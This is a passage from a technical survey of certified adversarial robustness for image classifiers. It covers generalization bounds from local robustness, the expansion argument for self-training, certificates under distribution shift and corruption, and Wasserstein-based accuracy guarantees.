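Even with a sound verifier and perfect sampling, the method of Blohm and colleagues allows some inputs on which the network is confident but not robust, as long as their total probability is below ε. If ε is 0.01 and a system handles a million images a day, almost 10,000 of them could be such inputs. There is also a chance of up to δ that the sample was unlucky and the true number is higher.

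An attacker may choose the perturbation, the starting image or both. A verifier checks every perturbation within ρ, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker picks the worst one, provided that the starting image is random. Methods that sample perturbations at random do not protect against an attacker who chooses the perturbation.

If the attacker can choose the starting image, that image's probability under the input distribution no longer matters. If the network is confident but non-robust on 1% of images, someone who collects 459 random images has a 99% chance of getting at least one such image, and may be able to identify it with a verifier or a strong attack.

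## Assumptions under which robustness implies accuracy on new inputs

Local checks on sampled inputs can show that a network is stable on almost all new inputs, but they do not show that it is accurate, since a classifier that always answers "ship" is stable on every input. To conclude that a stable network is also accurate, we need true labels for some inputs and an assumption that links those inputs to new ones.

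### Cells with almost constant loss

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, treat an input and its true label together as one example. They divide the space of all possible examples into K cells. The loss on an example is 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Suppose that the loss on a training example never differs by more than v from the loss on any other possible example in its cell. Then, for n independent training examples and with probability at least 1 − δ,

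|true error − training error| ≤ v + √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n).

The true error is the probability of misclassifying a new input from the same distribution. It averages the error over the cells, weighting each cell by its true probability, while the training error weights each cell by its share of the training examples. Within a cell, the two errors differ by at most v. The square root, or sampling term, limits the total difference λ between the two sets of weights. For one fixed group of cells, the chance that its share of the training examples exceeds its true probability by λ/2 or more is at most exp(−nλ²/2). K cells form 2^K groups, so the chance that this happens for at least one group is at most 2^K exp(−nλ²/2). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for λ gives the sampling term.

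A certificate can make v zero. If a cell is no wider than the certified radius of a training example in it, the classifier makes the same prediction throughout the cell. All examples in the cell also have the same label, so the classifier is right about all of them or wrong about all of them. This holds even if the true label changes inside the certified ball, because nearby inputs with different labels belong to different cells.

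In the running example, 20 intervals of width 0.05 and two labels make 40 cells. Suppose 85% of 60,000 training examples are correctly classified and certified at radius 0.05, the same share as in the whole distribution. The classifier makes no errors in any cell that contains one of these correctly classified, certified examples. With δ = 0.05, the sampling term is 0.03, so these cells have a total probability of at least 0.82. Accuracy on new inputs is therefore at least 82%, and the true accuracy is 90%.

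The sampling term grows quickly with the number of cells.

| Number of cells | Sampling term for 60,000 examples, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.48 |
| 43,000 | 1.00 |
| 10^785 (MNIST, width 0.1, ten labels) | about 10^390 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information above about 43,000 cells. With ten labels, splitting just 12 of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image into a dark half and a bright half already produces 40,960 cells. Making the cells small enough to fit inside typical certified balls would take far more than 43,000.

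Choosing larger cells to suit the training data would not solve this, because the theorem requires cells that do not depend on the training set. Suppose a classifier memorises its 60,000 training examples and is wrong about everything else. If one cell could contain exactly those examples and a second cell everything else, v and the training error would both be zero, and the bound would put the true error at no more than about 1%. Xu and Mannor allow a choice between partitions fixed in advance, one for each K, which raises the sampling term slightly, from 0.152 to 0.154 for 1,000 cells.

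### Counting only occupied cells

Xu and Mannor's bound counts every cell, including those that almost never receive an input. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, replace most of the dependence on K with the number T of cells that contain at least one training example. For a loss between 0 and 1, their sampling term is at most

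(√2 + 1) √(T ln(2K/δ) / n) + 2T ln(2K/δ) / n.

For 60,000 examples and a million cells, 100 of them occupied, this bound is 0.47, compared with 4.8 for the original bound. Kawaguchi and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that nobody can calculate their bound before seeing the training data.

They compared K, the total number of cells, with T, the number occupied by training images, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and other image collections. Using boxes of width 0.1, they found T to be far smaller. But K is 10^784 for MNIST even before the cells are split by label, so T would be far smaller even if every training image had its own cell. With that K, the new sampling term exceeds 1 once four cells are occupied, and MNIST occupies at least ten because each of the ten digits has its own label. T is probably close to 60,000, the number of training images, since balls of radius 0.2 around the training images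 contained no test images.

Kawaguchi and colleagues also reduce the number of cells by projecting each image to three random weighted averages of its pixels, which leaves fewer than 30 of 100 cells occupied. For 30 occupied cells, the formula above gives 0.16 and the original gives 0.05, although they call their bound significantly tighter here too. Images with similar averages can look completely different, so a certificate for one image does not show that the loss is constant across its cell.

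The bound is also weak because v is a maximum over all cells with training examples. In the running example, a cell for label 1 that runs from 0.575 to 0.625 contains both right and wrong predictions. This makes v equal to 1 and the bound useless, although only 10% of inputs are misclassified. Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, show that where classes overlap, this happens even with the best possible classifier. They replace the maximum with an average over cells, weighted by each cell's share of the training examples. The bad cell then adds only about 0.05 to the average.

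Than and colleagues calculated these bounds for 20 networks trained on ImageNet, with 10,000 cells centred on randomly chosen validation images. In the table below, the third column uses the maximum over all cells, the fourth averages the worst difference in loss within each cell, and the fifth averages the mean difference.

| Network | Reported error | Maximum over cells | Average of worst differences | Average of mean differences |
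|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 V1 | 0.302 | 1.527 | 1.527 | 0.917 |
| ResNet50 V2 | 0.191 | 1.379 | 1.377 | 0.633 |
| SwinTransformer B V2 | 0.159 | 1.345 | 1.342 | 0.551 |

The bounds based on worst differences, the kind that certificates can help establish, stayed above 1 for all 20 networks. Than and colleagues estimated those differences from validation images, which can underestimate them but not overestimate them, so the exact bounds would be at least as high.

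The bounds based on averages are below 1, but they don't need certificates. Estimating the averages requires labelled validation images, and the same 50,000 images would give the error rate directly, to within about 0.4 percentage points.

### Errors that must spread to their neighbours

The expansion argument uses robustness without dividing the input space into cells. It comes from *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020). In self-training, a network learns from labels that an earlier network predicted.

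If a network misclassifies an input, it gives the same wrong prediction to every input of the same class that is within distance ε and at which it is robust at radius ε. If most inputs are robust, a small group of misclassified inputs can therefore exist only if it has few neighbours in that class.

To make this precise, let all probabilities refer to inputs of one class. For a set V of such inputs, let N(V) be the set of inputs of that class within ε of some member of V, including V itself. The class expands by a factor c, greater than 1, if

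P(N(V)) ≥ min(c · P(V), 1) for every V with P(V) ≤ 1/2.

Let E be the set of misclassified inputs, with P(E) at most 1/2, and let m be the probability that an input is not robust at radius ε.

1. Every input in N(E) but outside E is correctly classified and lies within ε of a misclassified input of the same class.
2. The two predictions differ, so the correctly classified input is not robust. Such inputs therefore have a total probability of at most m.
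3. If c · P(E) is at most 1, expansion gives them a probability of at least (c − 1) · P(E).
4. Therefore P(E) ≤ m/(c − 1).

With c = 3 and m = 0.1, at most 5% of the class is misclassified. The definition needs the cap at 1 because a set of probability 1/2 would otherwise need a neighbourhood of probability 1.5. If P(E) were above 1/3, the neighbourhood of E would have probability 1, and all the correctly classified inputs would be non-robust. These inputs make up at least half the class, but m is 0.1, so P(E) cannot be above 1/3.

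In the running example at radius 0.05, class 0 contains the inputs below 0.5. All of them are robust, so m is zero and the bound correctly rules out errors. Class 1 contains the inputs above 0.5. The classifier gets 20% of them wrong, and the 20% between 0.55 and 0.65 are non-robust. The set that expands least is the half of the class at either end, such as 0.5 to 0.75. Its neighbourhood reaches 0.80, so c is only 1.2 and the bound is 0.2/0.2, or 100%.

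The bound is loose because c must hold for every set up to half the class, whereas the proof uses only the expansion of the error set. The error set runs from 0.5 to 0.6 and its neighbourhood extends to 0.65, so the neighbourhood is 1.5 times as large. Step 2 needs only the non-robust inputs that are correctly classified, which make up 10% of the class. Dividing 0.10 by 0.5, the expansion factor minus 1, gives 20%, which is exactly the error rate. But this calculation requires labels, because the error set can't be identified without them.

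Wei and colleagues count two inputs as neighbours if the balls around them overlap, so neighbours can be up to 2ε apart. An error then spreads from one neighbour to the other only if both are robust, so that both predictions match the prediction at a point in both balls. Robust errors have probability at most m/(c − 1) and non-robust errors at most m, so the total probability of error is at most mc/(c − 1). With the same c = 3 and m = 0.1, the limit is 15% instead of 5%, but larger neighbourhoods also increase c. For class 1 in the running example, c rises to 1.4 and the limit falls from 100% to 70%.

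### Some labels must already be right

The proof assumes that the network misclassifies at most half of the inputs in each class. The classifier that labels every image "ship" violates this assumption for the other nine CIFAR-10 classes.

Checking the assumption that the network classifies at least half of each class correctly takes very few labels. If its error rate on a class were above one half, the chance of it classifying eight random images of that class correctly would be below 0.4%. Correct results on eighty images, eight from each of the ten classes, would therefore support the assumption for all classes with at least 95% confidence. The expansion argument could then give a much stronger bound on accuracy without further labels.

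In self-training, the initial labels come from the earlier network. Wei and colleagues prove that the ideal new network, which matches these labels while staying as robust as possible, has an error rate of at most

2e/(c − 1) + 2cμ/(c − 1),

where e is the earlier network's error rate and μ the probability that the true label changes within a ball. This theorem requires c above 3. With c = 6, e = 10% and μ = 0, the error rate falls to at most 4%. The new network improves on its teacher because correctly labelled neighbours outnumber the errors.

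### Whether natural images have enough neighbours

Expansion can fail when a class consists of separate groups. In an earlier variant of the running example, the true label is 1 both above 0.6 and below 0.1. The classifier gets all the inputs below 0.1 wrong, and they make up 20% of class 1. No other input of that class lies within 0.05 of them, so expansion fails and robustness at this radius does not correct the errors.

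Expansion depends on every image that could occur, so a class can expand well even when the images in a dataset lie far apart. Wei and colleagues give the example of a class that follows a normal distribution in d dimensions, with standard deviation 1/√d in every direction. For d = 784, two random members are typically about 1.41 apart, and one standard deviation is 0.036. If a set has probability 1/2, adding all points within one standard deviation of it raises its probability to at least 0.84. The class therefore expands well at a distance about 40 times smaller than the typical gap between two samples.

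Nobody knows whether the distribution of photographs has this expansion property, because testing it requires the full distribution. Wei and colleagues instead used images from BigGAN, an image-generating network. They trained a classifier on ten broad classes, such as dogs, cars and fruit, and it misclassified 6.26% of the generated images. For 200 images from each class, they searched BigGAN's output for a similar image that the classifier got wrong. They found one within an L2 distance of 19.8 for 20% of the images, so the error set expanded by a factor of about 3.2.

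This supports the assumption for one error set, but only at a very large distance. The paper gives an average change of 0.024 per pixel, but this appears to be the average squared change, and the typical change per colour value is closer to 0.09. Even with overlapping balls, the network would have to be robust at a radius of 9.9, about 20 times Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet radius of 0.5. An L2 distance of 19.8 is also enough to change the true label, as with the goldfinch and the pineapple.

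On the generated images, self-training with a penalty for predictions that change under small perturbations raised accuracy from 93.74% to 95.69%. As the theory predicts, the new network corrected errors more often when the misclassified image was closer to a correctly labelled one. The penalty encourages robustness but does not prove it, so these results support the mechanism without giving a guarantee for a certified network.

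### Robustness on training images and on new ones

The expansion argument requires the probability m that a new input is non-robust, which may be much higher than the share of non-robust training inputs. Suppose the running example's classifier was trained on three inputs, 0.1 and 0.3 with label 0 and 0.9 with label 1. Its threshold is 0.6, halfway between the two nearest inputs with different labels. All three inputs are correctly classified and certified at radius 0.2. On new inputs, clean accuracy is 90%, but certified robust accuracy at that radius is 60%. Estimating m from the training inputs would give m = 0 and wrongly imply that the classifier makes no errors.

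Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that, in a simple model of the data, learning a robust classifier can take significantly more examples than learning an accurate one, whatever the training algorithm or type of model. They observed a similar gap in experiments on popular image datasets and suggested that it partly explains why robust classifiers are hard to train.

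Later theory gives conditions under which the gap should be small. Wei and colleagues bound the share of non-robust new inputs by the share of training inputs with a small margin, plus a term that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training inputs. The margin is the smallest disturbance, applied across all the network's layers together, that changes its prediction. The extra term grows with the size of the weights and contains unspecified constants, so the bound gives no figure for a particular network.

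The MNIST comparison by Bosman and colleagues used too few images to determine how large the gap is. An evaluator can estimate m without labels by running a sound verifier on new inputs instead of training images. The expansion factor c is harder to obtain because it depends on images that nobody has collected.

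## Inputs from a different distribution

A certificate stays valid when the input distribution changes, because it does not depend on how often inputs near its centre occur. Certified robust accuracy is an average over the original distribution, so it can be different on the new one.

In the running example, certified robust accuracy at radius 0.05 is 85% when inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. If the inputs in use are instead uniform between 0.4 and 0.8, it falls to 62.5%, because within that range the classifier is correct and certified only from 0.4 to 0.5 and from 0.65 to 0.8. If they all fall between 0.7 and 1, it is 100%. No test on inputs from the old distribution, however large, can show which of these will happen.

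### Why certified radii can grow far from the data

The certified radius of a linear classifier with no constant term is |w·x| / ‖w‖₂, so multiplying the input by a positive number t multiplies the radius by t. With w = (3, 4), the radius is 2.6 at (3, 1) and 26 at (30, 10), even if no input like (30, 10) has ever been observed. Adding the constant of −5 from the first section changes the radii to 1.6 and 25, so it makes little difference at the farther point.

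ReLU networks behave similarly far from the origin. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function plus a constant. A ray from the origin can't enter new regions forever, so it eventually stays in one. There, the gap between two scores eventually grows at a constant rate along the ray, unless both scores change at the same rate.

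Franco and colleagues use this to prove that for almost every non-zero input x there is a factor α such that the prediction is constant on the ball around αx. The theorem requires that no two classes have the same weights within a region and that the ball around αx fit inside one region. A ball of fixed size usually fits when α is large enough, because in almost every direction the ray's final region widens with distance from the origin.

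The two-neuron network from the first section shows what the condition on weights rules out. Its prediction is constant up to an L-infinity radius of 0.4 at (0.5, 0.4), and up to a radius of 4 at (5, 4). At (−1, 0.5), both hidden neurons are inactive and the margin is zero. The margin stays at zero when this input is scaled, so scaling never gives it a certificate.

The theorem matters most for inputs without fixed limits, such as unscaled sensor readings. Pixel values stay between 0 and 1, which limits how far a photograph can be scaled, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's setting is unlikely for images. Measurements are needed to find out whether networks readily certify unfamiliar images.

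### Certificates on images from other datasets

Franco and colleagues trained networks on one image collection, then ran the verifier GPUPoly on 1,000 test images from that collection and 1,000 from another. The second set contained natural images that no attacker had altered. A network that classifies traffic signs has no correct output for a photograph of a house number, so a useful check would reject the photograph.

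They measured how often a randomly chosen familiar image has a larger certified radius than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Chance would give 50%. They calculated the same figure for four standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs, the simplest of which uses the network's highest class probability.

| Familiar images and training | Unfamiliar images | Certified radius | Highest class probability | Best of the four detectors |
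|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | Letters | 81.9% | 79.3% | 91.4% |
| Digits, ordinary | Clothing | 78.3% | 85.7% | 91.9% |
| Traffic signs, adversarial | CIFAR-100 photographs | 58.2% | 58.7% | 68.1% |
| Traffic signs, adversarial | House numbers | 70.3% | 83.7% | 89.0% |
| Traffic signs, outlier exposure | CIFAR-100 photographs | 20.1% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Traffic signs, outlier exposure | House numbers | 34.2% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

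On digits, the certified radius was roughly as good as the simplest detector. The last two rows come from outlier exposure, which trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on unrelated images. Outlier exposure made the standard detectors almost perfect, but the CIFAR-100 photographs then had larger certified radii than the traffic signs about 80% of the time. A radius threshold low enough to accept 95% of the signs would have accepted 99.2% of these photographs.

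This is possible because a network's prediction can have low confidence and still be stable. If all the scores are nearly equal on an unfamiliar image but hardly change on nearby images, a tiny margin between the top two scores is enough for a large certified radius. Franco and colleagues recommend using certificates together with a separate detector.

Certificates also become a weaker filter for errors when familiar objects look different. On ordinary traffic signs, a right prediction usually had a larger certified radius than a wrong one. Franco and colleagues repeated the test on signs that they had altered at random. These are the results for the convolutional network with ordinary training:

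| Alteration | Accuracy | Chance that a right prediction has a larger radius than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 85.7% |
| Blur | 91.7% | 79.7% |
| Rotation by up to 30° | 63.8% | 69.0% |
| Rescaling by a factor of 0.1 to 1 | 38.6% | 50.9% |

After rescaling, most predictions were wrong, and the radius was almost useless for finding the right ones.

### Robustness and distance from the training data

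Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, measured each test image's average distance to its five nearest training images, comparing values in a late layer of a network instead of pixels. Among natural test images that the network classified correctly, attacks succeeded more often on those farther from the training data. The pattern held for adversarially trained networks and for a small CIFAR-10 network trained for certification. This is only a correlation, and unusual images may also be hard to classify for other reasons.

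In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues slightly altered the contrast and background of MNIST digits, which remained easy to read. They then attacked the altered images at L-infinity radius 0.1 to test a network that Wong and Kolter had trained for certification.

| Black pixels become | White pixels become | Accuracy before the attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unchanged) | 1 (unchanged) | 97.5% | 2.15% |
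| 0.025 | 0.975 | 97.5% | 5.55% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 97.5% | 28.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 97.5% | 30.1% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 97.4% | 86.35% |

These attacks also show that certified robust accuracy is at most about 95% on the original digits and 13% on those in the last row, if the success rates count only correctly classified images, as in the paper's main experiments.

No certificate has failed here. The images in the last row differ from the originals by at most 0.1 per pixel, so a certificate of radius 0.1 at the original guarantees that the altered image gets the same prediction. This helps explain why accuracy hardly changed. But an attack that starts from the altered image can change each pixel by another 0.1 and end up 0.2 from the original, where the certificate no longer applies.

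Distance from the training data does not always reveal such images. Zhang and colleagues tested an adversarially trained digit network with a stronger change, which turned black into 0.15 and white into 0.85. Attacks at radius 0.3 succeeded on 98.6% of the altered images, up from 9.7% before the change, but the images' distances to the training data barely changed.

### Unseen image styles and an unseen hospital

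In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) certified networks on natural images in a style missing from their training. The PACS collection contains images of the same types of object in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained on three styles and used randomized smoothing to certify predictions on the fourth. For changes to pixel values, a ResNet-50's average certified radius fell by only about 6%. They conclude that certified robustness carries over to unseen styles.

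That figure probably understates the loss. It concerns the average certified radius, which can hide a fall in accuracy. The paper describes this as an average over correctly classified images, and if so, new mistakes do not lower it. The paper's results on noisy images show a larger loss. With noise of σ = 0.25, networks trained on noisy images classified 91.4% of images correctly in the familiar styles and 75.1% in the unseen one.

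The result also varied with the unseen style. When that style was photographs, the average radius was larger than on the familiar styles, even though photographs were the least similar style by a standard measure of visual similarity. The networks had started from weights trained on ImageNet photographs, so photographs may not have been new to them.

The opposite happened with CAMELYON17, a collection of tissue images for tumour detection. Alhamoud and colleagues trained on images from four hospitals and tested on images from a fifth. Certified accuracy against pixel changes fell about four times as much as it did on PACS.

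They also attacked adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack at L-infinity radius 2/255. The results give upper bounds on the certified accuracy of those networks.

| Images | Clean accuracy, familiar → unseen | Accuracy under attack, familiar → unseen |
|---|---|---|
| PACS styles | 92.8% → 75.3% | 76.0% → 56.7% |
| Wildlife cameras at new sites | 71.6% → 27.5% | 52.9% → 4.0% |
| Hospitals | 95.3% → 91.4% | 83.3% → 61.0% |

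At the new hospital, clean accuracy fell by 4 points and accuracy under attack fell by 22, so someone who checked only clean accuracy would have missed the larger drop.

When the input distribution changes, the ranking of networks by robustness may change less than their robustness figures. Networks trained with TRADES withstood more attacks than the others on both familiar and unseen images. This evidence covers only two adversarial training methods and an undefended baseline.

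### Corrupted images

Real cameras and scanners also produce blur, noise and brightness changes without any attacker. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) took networks trained for certification and tested them on MNIST-C, a set of digits with 15 kinds of corruption that the networks had not seen in training. They measured ordinary accuracy on the corrupted digits as a share of accuracy on clean digits, so their results don't show how many corrupted digits a verifier could certify.

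Certified training preserved more accuracy than ordinary training on many of the corruptions, but it did badly when the brightness changed. Results on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs were similar, with gains for blur, noise and pixelation and losses for brightness and contrast. Mao and colleagues suggest that certified training helps mainly on images very close to the originals. A change in brightness alters every pixel at once and can move an image outside that range. They also found no strong link between how networks ranked on certified accuracy and how they ranked on corrupted digits, so the network with the highest certified accuracy may not be the best choice for poor-quality images.

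If engineers know which change to expect, they can include it in the certified region. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* includes a test called "real-world distribution shifts", in which a generative network learns to shear (slant) images of digits. The verifier analyses this network together with the classifier and tries to prove that every slanted version of a given digit gets the right label. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports results for 100 correctly classified images, with 20 minutes allowed for each. The verifier certified 76 for shear of size 0.1, but only 4 for size 0.2.

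These are still local certificates, and they are useful only if the generative network imitates the real change well.

### Bounding accuracy over a set of distributions

Some methods bound accuracy for every distribution close enough to the original one. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that inputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If half the inputs stay where they are and half move by 0.4, the distance is at most 0.2.

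Their classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each input once and then classifies the result. Let a be its accuracy on the original distribution. On every distribution within Wasserstein distance ε, measured in L2, its accuracy is at least

a − erf(ε / (2√2 σ)).

The term after the minus sign is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within ε/(2σ) of zero. The proof has three steps.

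1. Pair each old input with the new input it moves to, and call the distance between them d. The noise turns both into bell-shaped clouds that overlap. Because of the overlap, the chance of a correct answer differs between them by at most erf(d / (2√2 σ)).
2. Averaging this limit over all pairs bounds the difference in accuracy between the two distributions.
3. The curve flattens as d grows, so its average over the pairs is no higher than its value at the average distance, which is at most ε.

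With a = 80% and σ = 0.5, the guaranteed accuracy is 72.0% for ε = 0.1, 60.3% for ε = 0.25 and 41.7% for ε = 0.5. These figures cover natural shifts as well as attacks. An attacker may leave some images alone and change others a lot, as long as the average change stays within ε. Kumar and colleagues computed the guarantee for a whole distribution in about 25 seconds. The guarantee applies to overall accuracy and does not establish that any single prediction is stable.

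For changes of colour, Kumar and colleagues measure the distance between two images by how much someone must strengthen or weaken red, green and blue to turn one into the other. A small colour shift is then a short distance, even though it alters every pixel. One version of their classifier, which uses a single randomly chosen colour channel, had a certified accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10 for colour shifts of any size. But the distance is infinite between images that differ in anything other than colour, so this guarantee does not cover changes of style or subject.

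The method also assumes that an input keeps its label when it moves, and sets the distance between differently labelled examples to infinity. A change in how common the classes are therefore makes the Wasserstein distance infinite. If a larger share of images show tumours at a new hospital than at the old ones, the theorem gives no guarantee there, even if each type of tissue looks exactly the same.

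### Why the size of the shift is an assumption

The theorem gives the loss of accuracy for a given ε, but someone has to supply ε. Before a network is in use, there are no inputs from the new distribution to measure. Even afterwards, comparing two samples can badly overstate the distance between their distributions. No MNIST test image lies within 0.2 of a training image, so a direct comparison of the two sets would give a distance above 0.2, although both are supposed to come from the same distribution. With σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.2 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 16 points.

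*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives a related bound from a certified limit on how fast the loss can change. The bound's radius is either chosen in advance or estimated from data as an upper confidence bound. The bound also requires that the probability of each label at a given input stays the same. Otherwise it needs an extra term that cannot be estimated from unlabelled inputs.

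*Available Guardrails* (2026) shows how much such changes can affect statistical guarantees for systems that answer only some inputs, though it does not study robustness certificates. When 30% of inputs were outside the system's scope, only 75.3% of the accepted answers were right. Correcting exactly for the new mix of inputs raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of inputs. When the right answers changed but the inputs looked the same, the change could not be detected from the inputs. Recalibrating with new labels helped when the change was small, but the system then answered about half as many inputs. After a larger change, the recalibrated system answered none.

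Labelling new images can also replace guessing about ε. Running a verifier on a random sample of 500 labelled images from the new setting estimates certified robust accuracy there to within about 4.4 percentage points, provided the setting does not change again.
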